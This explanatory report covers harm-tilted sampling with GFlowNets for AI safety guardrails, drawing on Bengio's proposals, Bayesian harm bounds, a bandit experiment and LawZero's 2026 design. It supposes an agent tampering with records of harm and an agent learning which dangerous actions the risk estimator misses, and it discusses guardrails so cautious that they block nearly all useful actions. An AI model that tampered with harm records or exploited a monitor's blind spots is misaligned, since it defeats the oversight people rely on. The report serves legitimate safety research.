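# Harm-tilted target distributions for training amortized hypothesis samplers

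## Hypotheses, harm scores and samplers that learn a distribution

A harm-tilted sampler is a neural network that proposes explanations of a body of data, each with probability proportional to its plausibility times the harm it predicts from an action under consideration. It is intended for use in a guardrail, a check that blocks an AI system's action when the estimated risk of harm is too high. Most plausible explanations may imply that the action is safe. The guardrail needs to find those that predict harm, which can be so rare that ordinary sampling takes a very long time to produce one.

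The idea combines Bayesian statistics with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, a family of neural samplers introduced in 2021. In February 2024, Yoshua Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposed rejecting any action that some plausible hypothesis predicts will cause major harm, and training neural networks to look for such hypotheses. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a harm-tilted sampler on hypotheses about the world. The closest evidence comes from samplers with the same kind of target over test prompts, market scenarios and system failures.

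### Several explanations for the same data

A hypothesis, written h, is a candidate explanation of the data D that also predicts what an action would lead to. Bayes' rule gives its probability once the data are in:

```
P(h|D) = P(h) · P(D|h) / P(D)
```

P(h) is the prior, the plausibility of h before seeing the data. Bengio suggests favouring short hypotheses, with a prior proportional to 2^(-L), where L is the length of the hypothesis in some description language. P(D|h) is the likelihood, which measures how well h accounts for the data. P(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood over every hypothesis. Dividing prior times likelihood by P(D) gives the posterior, whose probabilities add up to one. It is called the "plain posterior" here because it is not yet weighted by harm.

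More data usually shrinks the set of hypotheses with notable posterior probability, but some ambiguities remain after any amount of passive observation. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. If two variables A and B are correlated, observations alone cannot in general distinguish "A causes B" from "B causes A", although the two hypotheses imply different effects of an intervention.

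Suppose A is whether a valve is open, B is whether the pressure in a tank is high, and the logs show that the two go together. Either opening the valve raises the pressure, or high pressure trips the valve. An AI system now proposes to force the valve open. Write x for this context and action, and s(h,x) for the harm score, which is the probability of harm that h gives for x. With invented numbers:

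| Hypothesis | Plain posterior P(h\|D) | Harm score s(h,x) |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| B causes A | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| No causal link | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Averaged over the posterior, the probability of harm is about 0.37. A learning method that settles on a single best-fitting explanation will give either 0.80 or 0.01, depending on which of two equally good explanations it finds. Bengio criticizes maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning for this reason. Their training objectives don't require a model to keep the other explanations, so it can be confidently wrong about something that matters.

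### Why nobody can simply list the hypotheses

With two variables there are three causal graphs, and the table above gives the whole posterior. Niu, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training*, give the number of directed acyclic graphs (arrows between variables, with no loops) as about 29,000 for five variables and 4.18 × 10^18 for ten. A computer that scored a billion graphs a second would need about 130 years to score all the ten-variable graphs. Bengio has a far larger space in mind, where a hypothesis can be any computer program.

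Almost all of the difficulty is in computing P(D). The prior times the likelihood is often easy to compute for any one hypothesis, but summing this product over all hypotheses is infeasible. We can therefore compute the relative weights of two hypotheses but not their actual probabilities.

The traditional way around this is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from some hypothesis and repeatedly makes a small random change, accepting or rejecting it according to the relative weights. If run for long enough, the chain visits hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. But Jain and colleagues note that when the good hypotheses sit in small, widely separated regions, the time to get from one region to another can grow exponentially.

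An amortized sampler shifts computation to a training phase. A neural network is trained once to draw from the target distribution, and afterwards each draw takes a short pass through the network, with no chain to run. This matters for a guardrail, which would face a new proposed action every time. The network might also generalize. If it has found good hypotheses at three corners of a square, it might predict that the fourth is worth trying, which a chain making small random moves cannot do. How well the network generalizes depends on whether the space of hypotheses has that kind of regularity.

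### Building a hypothesis one piece at a time

A GFlowNet is an amortized sampler that builds each object step by step. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DAG-GFlowNet, which is designed to sample causal-style graphs from their posterior and is the closest example to this report's subject.

The *states* are all the loop-free graphs on these variables, and construction starts from the empty one. The *forward policy* is a neural network that takes the current graph and gives a probability to each next move, which is either adding one arrow or stopping. Six arrows are available at the start. If the first draw is A→B, the program rules out A→B, which is already there, and B→A, which would close a loop, so four arrows and the stop move remain. If the next draws are B→C and then stop, the finished hypothesis is the chain A→B→C.

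Each finished object has a *reward*, a non-negative weight R(h). For a plain posterior, the reward is prior times likelihood, R(h) = P(h) · P(D|h), which can be computed without knowing P(D). The *partition function* Z is the sum of R(h) over all objects, so for the plain posterior Z is the intractable P(D). The GFlowNet learns Z along with its other parameters. A harm-tilted sampler works the same way but multiplies the reward by the harm score.

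That leaves the *backward policy*, which corrects for the number of ways to build a graph. The sampler could have added B→C first and A→B second and reached the same graph, and a graph with k arrows has k! possible construction orders. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GFlowNets, proved that a sampler which treats every order as a separate object draws h in proportion to n(h) · R(h), where n(h) is the number of orders. Such a sampler would draw a ten-arrow graph about 3.6 million times as often as a one-arrow graph with the same reward. The backward policy gives probabilities for undoing the construction, by assigning each arrow in a graph a probability of having been added last. Deleu and colleagues fixed it to be uniform, so each of the k! orders gets a share of 1/k!.

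### Trajectory balance

Training needs a loss, a number that is zero when the sampler is right. DAG-GFlowNet used one that checks a single construction step at a time. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced one that checks a whole path from the empty object to the finished one. For a path τ that ends in h:

```
Loss(τ) = ( log [ Z · P_F(τ) / ( R(h) · P_B(τ|h) ) ] )²
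```

P_F(τ) is the product of the forward policy's probabilities along the path, and P_B(τ|h) is the product of the backward policy's probabilities for retracing it from h. The forward policy is a neural network, the backward policy can be one too, and Z is a learned number.

If the chain A→B→C has reward 0.03 and the true Z is 0.2, the sampler should produce it 15 percent of the time. The chain can be built in two orders, and the uniform backward policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The loss on either path is zero when 0.2 · P_F(τ) = 0.03 · 0.5, so each path needs a forward probability of 0.075, for a total of 0.15. If the network gives one path a probability of only 0.0075, the ratio inside the logarithm is 0.1 and the loss is about 5.3. A gradient step then raises the probabilities of the moves on that path and the estimate of Z.

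The general argument has the same shape. If the loss is zero on every path, then for every path

```
Z · P_F(τ) = R(h) · P_B(τ|h)
```

We can sum this equality over all paths that end in a particular h. The forward probabilities add up to the total probability of producing h, so the left side becomes Z times that probability. The right side becomes R(h), because R(h) is a common factor and the backward probabilities add up to one, since retracing from h must follow some path. The probability of producing h is therefore R(h)/Z. These probabilities must add up to one over all h, so Z equals the sum of all the rewards. Zero loss everywhere therefore gives a sampler that draws in exact proportion to reward, and also gives the partition function Z.

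The argument requires the loss to be zero on every path. Checking them all is infeasible, so training evaluates the loss on a sample of paths, usually drawn from the forward policy with a little added randomness. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) point out in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* that any sampling process that gives every path some chance leads to the same zero-loss solution. This justifies off-policy training, which means learning from objects that something other than the current sampler provides. They also point out that training corrects errors only on the paths sampled during training.

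### Sampling in proportion to reward, and maximizing it

Standard reinforcement learning also builds its output step by step and scores the result, but it trains for the highest expected reward. A policy that always produces the same best hypothesis is therefore optimal, which is the failure described above for the valve example.

Bengio and colleagues compared the two aims on the hypergrid, a four-dimensional test grid with eight cells to a side, or 4,096 cells in all. The sampler starts at one corner and at each step either increases one coordinate or stops and collects the reward of its cell. The grid has 16 high-reward peaks, one near each corner. Rewards are moderate on the plateaus around the peaks and close to zero in the wide troughs between the plateaus. If the trough reward is 0.01 (one of three settings they tried), each corner region holds about 5 percent of the total reward,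 so a sampler that matches the target should land in a given region about once in twenty draws.

Their GFlowNet recovered all 16 peaks. An MCMC baseline needed exponentially more samples to reach the same accuracy. Proximal Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement learning method, also found every peak, but much more slowly, and only with its bonus for random behaviour set far above the usual level. Soft Actor-Critic, another method with such a bonus, found at most 10 and tended to concentrate its probability on one peak.

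This 2021 result deserves some caution. The Soft Actor-Critic figure appears in an appendix, where Bengio and colleagues explain that they could not find settings that did better, so the weak baseline may partly reflect tuning. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) recasts GFlowNet training as reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus and an adjusted reward, and a method from that family converged faster than trajectory balance on hypergrids. The two outcomes differ because training aims at different targets, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can aim at the proportional one.

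### Modes, and three ways to get them wrong

*Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* (2023) defines a mode on the hypergrid as a local region that reaches the maximum reward, and a grid with D dimensions has 2^D of them. A looser definition works better for hypotheses, where a mode is a hypothesis, or a cluster of similar hypotheses, that has notable probability under the target. It need not be the highest peak.

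Bengio sorts the errors of a trained sampler into missing modes, spurious modes and locally inaccurate probabilities, and he does not rank them equally.

Locally inaccurate probabilities are the mildest error. The sampler has the right hypotheses but gives them somewhat wrong probabilities. The original GFlowNet paper gives an example from an experiment on generating drug-like molecules. When Bengio and colleagues plotted the learned weights against the true rewards on logarithmic scales, the slope was 0.58, where a perfect fit would give 1, so the sampler was underrating the best molecules. Bengio expects further training to correct these errors and the training error to give some idea of their size.

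A spurious mode is an implausible hypothesis that the sampler treats as plausible. Bengio regards this as tolerable in a safety setting, since at worst a false alarm blocks a harmless action. Spurious modes are also easy to catch, because the sampler produces them and checking them against the data exposes the error. His reasoning fits a rule that rejects an action when any plausible hypothesis predicts harm. It fits less well if the guardrail averages over samples, because probabilities sum to one and a spurious hypothesis that predicts no harm takes weight away from those that predict harm.

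A missing mode is a mode that the trained sampler gives almost no probability. Removing "A causes B" from the valve table and rescaling the other two rows lowers the estimated probability of harm from 0.37 to 0.01, and nothing in the remaining samples suggests a problem. Bengio calls this the really serious danger, because drawing more samples does not reveal what the sampler has left out.

The loss does not reveal missing modes either. In the earlier chain A→B→C, if the forward policy gives one of the two paths a probability of one in a billion instead of 0.075, the loss on that path is about 329. But a sampler that trains on its own draws meets the path about once in a billion draws, so the path adds only about 0.0000003 to the average loss, and the training curve looks flat. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) describes how the balance conditions can be badly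 violated on undiscovered modes while the measured loss looks converged. Every object keeps some positive probability, so "missing" means out of reach on a realistic budget. Bigger batches barely help, since reaching a region that has probability ε per draw takes about 1/ε draws.

Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GFlowNets address the mode dropping seen in older methods, but recent results show that GFlowNets can still miss modes. In *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (2026), a single GFlowNet on a two-dimensional grid with eight peaks collapsed onto one of them. Younis and colleagues tested several ways of spreading the work over many GFlowNets on a genomic design task with 1,024 optima. With 64 networks, their best method covered 39 percent of the optima, compared with 31 percent for networks trained independently and 20 percent for networks that pooled their gradients. Both papers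 propose remedies and use landscapes with many separated peaks, so their results don't establish how often GFlowNets miss modes in general.

These samplers may also scale poorly. Deleu and colleagues closely matched the exact posterior on graphs small enough for a computer to enumerate it. When *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025) ran the same software with default settings on datasets of 17 or more variables, it froze and had made no progress after 12 hours. That is one implementation from 2022, and a better-engineered one might well handle more variables, but it would still be far from sampling hypotheses in the form of arbitrary programs.

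## Why a guardrail would look for harmful explanations

If an explanation has a posterior probability of 0.1 percent, a hundred draws from the posterior will miss it about 90 percent of the time. A guardrail can draw many more samples or use a sampler that favours explanations predicting harm. The second approach leads to using the product of plausibility and harm as the sampler's target.

### The February 2024 proposal

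In the December talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) asked how Bayesian posteriors might yield quantitative safety guarantees. Two months later, Bengio proposed a rule that an action is safe if no plausible hypothesis predicts harm from it. Some hypothesis h* is correct, or at least the best account of the data that a human could conceive, so it must be among the plausible ones. If h* predicts major harm from an action, then at least one plausible hypothesis does too. The argument assumes genuine data, since consistently false records could make h* look implausible.

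To apply the rule, Bengio would reject the action x if some hypothesis h satisfies

```
P(h, harm | x, D) > threshold
```

The left side is the probability that h is correct and that harm follows. If the mere proposal of an action carries no information about which hypothesis is correct, this joint probability splits into the two familiar factors:

```
P(h, harm | x, D) = P(h|D) · s(h,x)
```

To find such an h, Bengio suggests sampling from P(h | harm, x, D), the posterior as it would stand if somebody had taken the action and harm had followed. Bayes' rule gives

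```
P(h | harm, x, D) = P(h|D) · s(h,x) / P(harm | x, D)
```

The denominator is the same for every h, so this distribution is proportional to plausibility times harm score. It is the harm-tilted target.

In the valve example, the products are 0.36 for "A causes B", 0.0045 for "B causes A" and 0.001 for no link, so about 98 percent of the tilted draws would be "A causes B". The gain is larger when the dangerous explanation is rare. If "A causes B" had a posterior of 0.01 and the harmless explanations shared the rest, it would make up 1 percent of draws from the plain posterior and nearly half of the tilted draws.

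Bengio compares this to a person who hesitates because a plausible worst case has come to mind. The word "harm" also needs interpreting, so a hypothesis would combine an account of the world with a reading of "harm". The posterior would cover the plausible readings, given everything that people have written. Bengio would not ask people to label examples of harm, because a network could easily overfit the labels.

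The threshold can miss harm that is spread across many near-identical hypotheses, a problem that sampling mostly avoids. Suppose "A causes B" comes in 10,000 versions that differ only in irrelevant detail, each with a posterior of 0.000045. Each product is then 0.000036, so a threshold of 0.01 misses all of them, although together they make harm 36 percent likely. About 98 percent of tilted draws would still land on one of these versions. A space of computer programs is full of such near-duplicates, so a workable rule would have to group them or add up their products.

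### With enough independent data, the maximizer bounds the risk

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, replaced the informal argument with theorems. They picture a committee in which one unknown member holds the correct theory. A vote on whether an action is harmful gives the wrong answer when that member is outvoted. The most pessimistic member's estimate can't understate the true risk, but acting on it gives a far-fetched theory as much influence as a well-supported one. The theorems therefore use each theory's posterior probability.

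Their Proposition 3.3 covers i.i.d. data, meaning independent observations that all come from one fixed distribution. Let h̃ be the hypothesis with the largest product P(h|D) · s(h,x). Then, with probability one, there is some number of observations N after which

```
s(h*,x) ≤ s(h̃,x)
```

The maximizer's harm score is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proposition assumes a countable set of hypotheses, a positive prior for h*, and no two hypotheses with the same distribution over observations.

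The proof takes two steps. By a 1949 theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob, the posterior of h* tends to 1 under these conditions, so after enough data h* is the most probable hypothesis. Then

```
P(h*|D) · s(h̃,x)  ≥  P(h̃|D) · s(h̃,x)  ≥  P(h*|D) · s(h*,x)
```

The first inequality holds because h* is at least as probable as h̃, and the second because h̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(h*|D) gives the result. The guardrail uses the product only to pick out h̃, then compares the harm score of h̃ with its limit. In the valve example, it would compare 0.80 with the limit, whereas the February rule would compare 0.36 with the threshold.

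The bound can fail before N observations, and the proposition doesn't give a value for N. If h* has a posterior of 0.05 and a harm score of 0.5, while a rival has 0.9 and 0.1, the rival has the larger product of posterior and harm score, so the guardrail returns 0.1 instead of 0.5. Bengio and colleagues note that the logarithm of the ratio between the posteriors of h* and a rival grows on average by a fixed amount per observation, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. If the rival starts with a thousand times the prior and the divergence is 0.01, h* needs about 700 observations to match the rival's posterior.

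The two causal explanations of the valve don't meet the last condition, because they fit any amount of passively logged data equally well, and h* may never pull ahead. Even so, the maximizer understates the risk only if the ratio of its posterior to that of h* is larger than the ratio of h*'s harm score to its own. With harm scores of 0.80 and 0.01, the prior would have to favour the harmless explanation by more than 80 to 1 for this to happen.

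### Data that depend on earlier actions

An agent's actions change what it observes next, so its data are rarely i.i.d., and the posterior probability of h* need not approach 1. But a weaker result holds when the data come from h*. If D_t is the data up to time t, then W_t = 1/P(h*|D_t) does not increase in expectation.

For example, let h* be "fair coin" and the only rival "heads 90 percent of the time", with equal priors, so W starts at 2. After heads, W is 2.8, and after tails it is 1.2. If the coin is fair, these outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 2. By Ville's inequality, the probability that W ever reaches a level L is at most its starting value divided by L. Setting L = 1/(δ · P(h*)), where P(h*) is the prior, makes this bound δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of h* never falls below δ · P(h*).

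Proposition 4.3 follows in one line. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time t and for every context and action x,

```
s(h*,x)  ≤  max over h of [ P(h|D_t) · s(h,x) ] / ( δ · P(h*) )
```

The harm score of h* equals its product divided by its posterior. Its product can't exceed the largest product, and its posterior may have dropped as low as δ · P(h*), so the bound is the largest product divided by δ · P(h*). The paper writes the prior P(h*) as P(i*) and takes a supremum.

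This makes the bound very loose. If h* has a prior of 1/1,024 and δ is 0.05, dividing by both multiplies the largest product by 20,480. A product of 0.36 then gives an upper limit of about 7,400 on a probability. The bound falls below 1 only if every product is below about 0.00005. Under the 2^(-L) prior that Bengio favours, a correct hypothesis 100 bits long would make the factor about 2.5 × 10^31. Applying the proposition also requires the prior of h*, which nobody knows, so in practice somebody has to assume a lower limit for it.

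Proposition 4.5 is much stronger. Sort the hypotheses from most to least probable, and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the running total up to and including it. If α is below δ · P(h*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every t and for every x,

```
s(h*,x)  ≤  max over the kept hypotheses of s(h,x)
```

The kept set always contains h* because the posterior of h* stays above α and the running total never exceeds 1. The bound is a harm score, so it can't exceed 1. In the valve example, α = 0.2 keeps both causal explanations and gives a bound of 0.80. With α = 0.6, the set holds only one of them, and an arbitrary tie-break decides whether the bound is 0.80 or 0.01.

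Keeping several hypotheses could also let a guardrail block an agent's first attempt to tamper with records of harm. Suppose one hypothesis tracks whether harm occurs and another tracks whether somebody records harm. They agree while the recording works, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Tampering would produce data that favour the second hypothesis, but until then a small enough α very likely keeps both in the set. The guardrail could then block the attempt if the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering as harm.

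Proposition 4.5 uses plausibility as a cut-off, then compares the hypotheses that pass by harm alone. The product that defines the harm-tilted target appears only in the other two propositions, one of which needs i.i.d. data while the other is usually too loose to use. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer the set of hypotheses that pass the cut-off, but they add that approximating it is much harder than approximating the posterior. A harm-tilted sampler could still propose members of that set that predict harm, although its target doesn't match the best of the three bounds.

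### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms whose average rewards are unknown. There are ten arms, each with ten known on/off features. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has on. Each pull adds random noise with a variance of 1. The hypotheses are the 1,024 possible vectors, all equally probable at the start.

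The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a single reward exceeds a limit, set at roughly the average reward expected of the best arm. The agent favours arms with high expected reward, so it tends to choose the arms most likely to cause an explosion. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. Before each pull, a guardrail forbids every arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeds a cut-off C, and the episode ends if no arm remains.

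One experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes for several values of C. The first used the true vector, which no real guardrail could know. The second used the average probability of harm over the posterior, and the other two used Propositions 3.3 and 4.5.

| Guardrail | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| True vector | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior average | No deaths at small C; frequent deaths and generally less reward than the true vector at larger C |
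| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Rarely rejects an arm; many deaths |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Rejects almost everything; few deaths, little reward |
| Proposition 3.3 | About as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with low α |

The deaths at C = 0.1 in the first row come from repetition. An agent that takes a 10 percent risk 25 times has about a 93 percent chance of dying, even though the guardrail assessed every pull correctly.

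The Proposition 3.3 guardrail operates outside its assumptions. The agent's choices shift as it learns, so the observations are not i.i.d., and different vectors can give identical rewards, for instance if no arm has a certain feature. The guardrail is cautious partly because all the vectors are equally probable before the first pull, so the largest product belongs to the vector that makes the arm look most dangerous. For every arm, that is the vector of ten ones. Pulling arms would correct this, but the guardrail may forbid the pulls. The broken assumptions did no visible damage in this game beyond lost reward, but in another setting they could lead to underestimates.

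Each vector has a prior of 1/1,024, so Proposition 4.5's guarantee is informative only when α is below about 0.001, and a guardrail with α near 0 hardly lets the agent play. At intermediate α, the guardrail did about as well as the plain posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In a separate run without a guardrail, the bound overestimated the true risk more often than the theory requires, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an underestimate.

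The experiment provides much evidence about decision rules but none about search, because a computer can score all 1,024 vectors before every pull. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (Bengio, 2024) describes these simulations as toy settings that allow exact Bayesian calculations.

### What a sampler could add

No computer can search a realistic space of hypotheses for the largest product or sort the hypotheses by posterior, and the harm scores change with every proposed action. Bengio and colleagues suggest using an amortized sampler at a low temperature, which sharpens the target distribution so that samples concentrate near the maximum. Bengio had earlier suggested using the tilted distribution without sharpening it.

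A single draw can be enough to reject an action. Once the sampler has produced a hypothesis h, a program can compute its prior, likelihood and harm score, and this check doesn't depend on how well the sampler was trained. The check is necessary because a tilted sampler always returns a hypothesis, even for an action that every plausible hypothesis rates as safe. Turning prior times likelihood into a posterior also requires dividing by P(D). A program can estimate P(D) by summing prior times likelihood over the hypotheses found so far. This sum is at most P(D), so any error overstates the posterior and makes the guardrail more cautious.

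Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. If the sampler matched its target exactly, 300 draws without a dangerous hypothesis would be good evidence that such hypotheses make up less than about 1 percent of the target. But a trained sampler may miss a mode of the target, and then the draws show only what it has learned to produce. Bengio mentions two ways to get stronger evidence when a search finds nothing. One is to keep training and sampling at run time, much as the Go program AlphaGo refines its first guess by searching. The other is to prove mathematically that no hypothesis exceeds the threshold, an approach the researcher David Dalrymple is pursuing. Bengio would also seed the search with theories people have already written down.

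A failed search for harmful explanations is even weaker evidence of safety when an agent proposes the actions, because the agent may have learned which dangerous actions the risk estimator misses. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems.

### The objection that nothing would ever be allowed

In the discussion *Bengio's Alignment Proposal* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wondered whether the February rule would "paralyze the AI and make it useless". Another made the worry more precise with the hypothesis "harm follows whenever a human would not understand what is going on". This hypothesis is short, so its prior isn't tiny, and it is consistent with everything that has happened in situations people do understand.

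Suppose, for illustration, that the hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write down than the leading explanation and fits the data equally well. Its posterior is about a millionth of the leader's, and more data of the same kind won't reduce it. A threshold of 0.01 on the product would exclude it. Proposition 4.5 with an α below a millionth would usually include it, and the guardrail would then reject every action that people don't fully understand. A harm-tilted sampler would make things worse if the ordinary hypotheses all gave harm scores around one in a billion, because most of its draws would be this hypothesis.

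The same commenter doubted that a full posterior would improve much on an ensemble, a handful of networks trained from different starting points, which amounts to a few samples from the posterior. An ensemble of N networks can't measure probabilities below about 1/N, but the commenter argued that at such low probabilities some strange hypothesis will always predict harm. The case for harm-tilted sampling probably depends on this point. Plain sampling will find the dangerous explanations that are fairly probable, but if very improbable ones matter too, the guardrail may never approve anything.

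An ensemble of five networks misses an explanation with a 5 percent posterior probability about three times in four, yet few people would board an aircraft with a 5 percent chance of a fatal design flaw. One commenter pointed out that an explicit posterior would let the operator choose, case by case, how improbable a hypothesis has to be before the guardrail ignores it. Another expected operators to misuse this freedom by lowering the caution setting until the system did something useful.

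In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues concede the main point. They list overcaution as the first open problem and accept that some simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful however much data comes in. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour for the agent, an idea from earlier work by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter. Demonstrations should help with the actions the mentor takes but would help less with new ones, where the objection is strongest. For safety-critical decisions, Bengio and colleagues openly prefer to err on the side of prudence.

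A related complaint was that scoring whether a hypothesis implies harm requires getting a truthful answer from a model about outcomes that people can't check, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. One of the paper's co-authors agreed, in an Alignment Forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part and may require solving this problem.

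### The 2026 design

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the current plan at LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded. The paper offers a formal argument but no implementation. It centres on the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement in ordinary language and a context and estimates the posterior probability that the statement is true. The training data distinguish established facts from claims, so "the manual says the valve is safe" counts as evidence that the manual says so. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

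For hard queries, a second network, the Explainer, proposes a small set of unobserved statements that might bear on the answer, sometimes with a structure linking them. The Predictor assigns truth values to these statements and uses them to answer the query, and the system averages over several such sets. If the query involves somebody's claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true. The proposed statements partly replace the whole hypotheses used in 2024, when one open problem was already that a complete theory of the data might be too large to handle.

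The guardrail asks the Predictor for the probability of a designated harm H twice, once assuming that the system releases its answer and once assuming that it withholds it. It then compares the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)):

```
excess = max( 0, log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld) )
```

The system withholds the answer if the excess reaches a preset level. Raising the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.3 percent gives an excess of 1.1, while raising it from 30 to 32 percent gives only 0.09, although the second adds ten times as much absolute risk. The measure is therefore stricter about rare disasters than about harm that is already likely. Another objection in the LessWrong discussion was that doing nothing can also cause harm. Comparing an answer with withholding it partly addresses this, because risks that exist anyway no longer count against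 the answer. Bengio and colleagues still assume that withholding is the conservative choice, and they leave cases where it isn't for separate analysis. They also note that many small, acceptable increases could add up over a deployment, as the risks did in the bandit.

The Explainer proposes statements relevant to whatever query it receives, and nothing in this design steers it toward harm. When the query concerns harm, the statements may count for or against it. Training must give harm queries a minimum share of the weight, which should make the Predictor more accurate on them, but this is different from searching for the worst plausible explanation. The 2024 bounds take a maximum, while the 2026 guardrail relies on an average and needs a set level of caution to make up the difference.

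That does not solve the problem of rare explanations. If a dangerous statement has a 0.1 percent chance of being true and the system averages over 20 sampled sets, there is about a 98 percent chance that it never samples a case in which the statement holds. The Predictor's direct estimate might still account for the possibility, depending on how well the Predictor learned about something so rare. A harm-tilted proposal would fit most naturally in the guardrail, because the paper bars consequence-dependent signals from the Predictor's training and lets the guardrail weigh consequences openly.

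## The harm-tilted target and what it weights

For a context and proposed action x, the harm-tilted target is the distribution

```
π(h|x) = P(h|D) · s(h,x) / Z(x)

Z(x) = sum over all h of P(h|D) · s(h,x)
```

The formula works with any non-negative score s, and the choice of score determines which dangerous explanations the sampler proposes most often. If s is the probability of harm under h, as in the examples so far, π and Z(x) both have a simple meaning.

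### The posterior, given that harm occurs

The target is then the posterior updated on harm having occurred, provided that harm is independent of the data given h and x, and that the proposal of x gives no information about h. Under the same conditions, Z(x) is the total posterior probability of harm, which was 0.37 in the valve example.

The condition on the proposal can fail. An agent may propose to shut a valve because it has seen a gauge that the guardrail can't read, and then the proposal is evidence about h. A guardrail can treat x as an intervention, meaning an action imposed from outside, but it then ignores that evidence. Bengio and colleagues make a similar choice in the 2026 design, where releasing an answer counts as an intervention that can change estimates of later events but not of earlier ones.

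Engineers who test autonomous vehicles and robots use the same identity. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) defines a distribution over simulated runs conditional on failure, with the total probability of failure as the denominator. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) treats the search for failures as Bayesian inference of such a distribution.

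Anyone who took π(h|x) for the present probability of h would greatly overestimate the danger.

### A vibrating pump

Suppose a pump vibrates, the maintenance logs leave five explanations, and an AI system proposes to run the pump faster. With invented numbers:

| Explanation | P(h\|D) | s(h,x) | Product | Tilted share | Share ÷ posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose mounting bolt | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 5.6% | 0.06 |
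| Worn bearing | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 | 9.9% | 1.2 |
| Cracked rotor | 0.015 | 0.6 | 0.0090 | 55.9% | 37 |
| Cracked casing | 0.004 | 0.9 | 0.0036 | 22.4% | 56 |
| Cracked casing and jammed relief valve | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.0010 | 6.2% | 62 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0161 | 100% | |

The probability of harm is 1.61 percent. The probability that a hundred draws all miss the jammed valve is 90 percent under the plain posterior and 0.2 percent under the tilted target.

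Plausibility still matters after the tilt. The jammed valve has the highest harm score, but the cracked rotor gets nine times as many draws because it is 15 times as plausible. The loose bolt is almost certainly the pump's problem, but it appears in only about one in 18 tilted draws, so these draws alone are a poor guide to what the mechanic should fix.

The last column is π(h|x) divided by P(h|D), which equals s(h,x)/Z(x), so a hypothesis gains weight only if its harm score is above the average, Z(x). The worn bearing's score of 0.02 is only slightly above the average of 0.0161, so its weight changes little. No hypothesis can gain more than a factor of 1/Z(x), which is 62 here. For the valve, where harm had a probability of 0.37, the largest possible gain is 2.7, so tilting is hardly worthwhile. If the probability of harm is one in a million, a hypothesis that makes harm certain becomes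 a million times more common among the draws.

The closest precedent for training a network on such a target comes from statistics. In *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration*, Goliński, Wood and Rainforth (2019) trained networks to sample in proportion to a posterior times the function they wanted to average over it. In one test, the function was 1 if an unknown quantity exceeded a given level and 0 otherwise. Even large samples from a network trained on the plain posterior typically included no case above that level, so the estimated probability of exceeding it was zero.

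To turn tilted samples into a probability, Goliński and colleagues estimate P(D) · Z(x) with one network and P(D) with another, then divide the first by the second. In another test, a doctor had to decide whether to give an invasive cancer treatment based on two noisy measurements of a tumour. The plain-posterior method needed about 10,000 samples to match the accuracy of the new method with two samples from each network. They found little gain where the function hardly changed the shape of the posterior. For a guardrail, this corresponds to an action that is about equally risky under every plausible hypothesis.

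### One sampler for every action

With the harm score included, the GFlowNet's reward is

```
R(h|x) = P(h) · P(D|h) · s(h,x)
```

Summing this over all hypotheses gives P(D) · Z(x), the partition function the GFlowNet learns. P(D) is the same for every action, so it cancels when the partition function of one action is divided by that of another, leaving the ratio of their probabilities of harm.

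The reward depends on x, so the right sampler does too. Suppose the AI system now proposes to postpone the pump's oil change, which has a harm score of 0.5 if the bearing is worn and 0.001 otherwise. The probability of harm is 4.1 percent, and the worn bearing should make up 98 percent of the draws. A sampler trained for the faster pump would propose the worn bearing in 10 percent of draws and cracks unrelated to oil in 84 percent.

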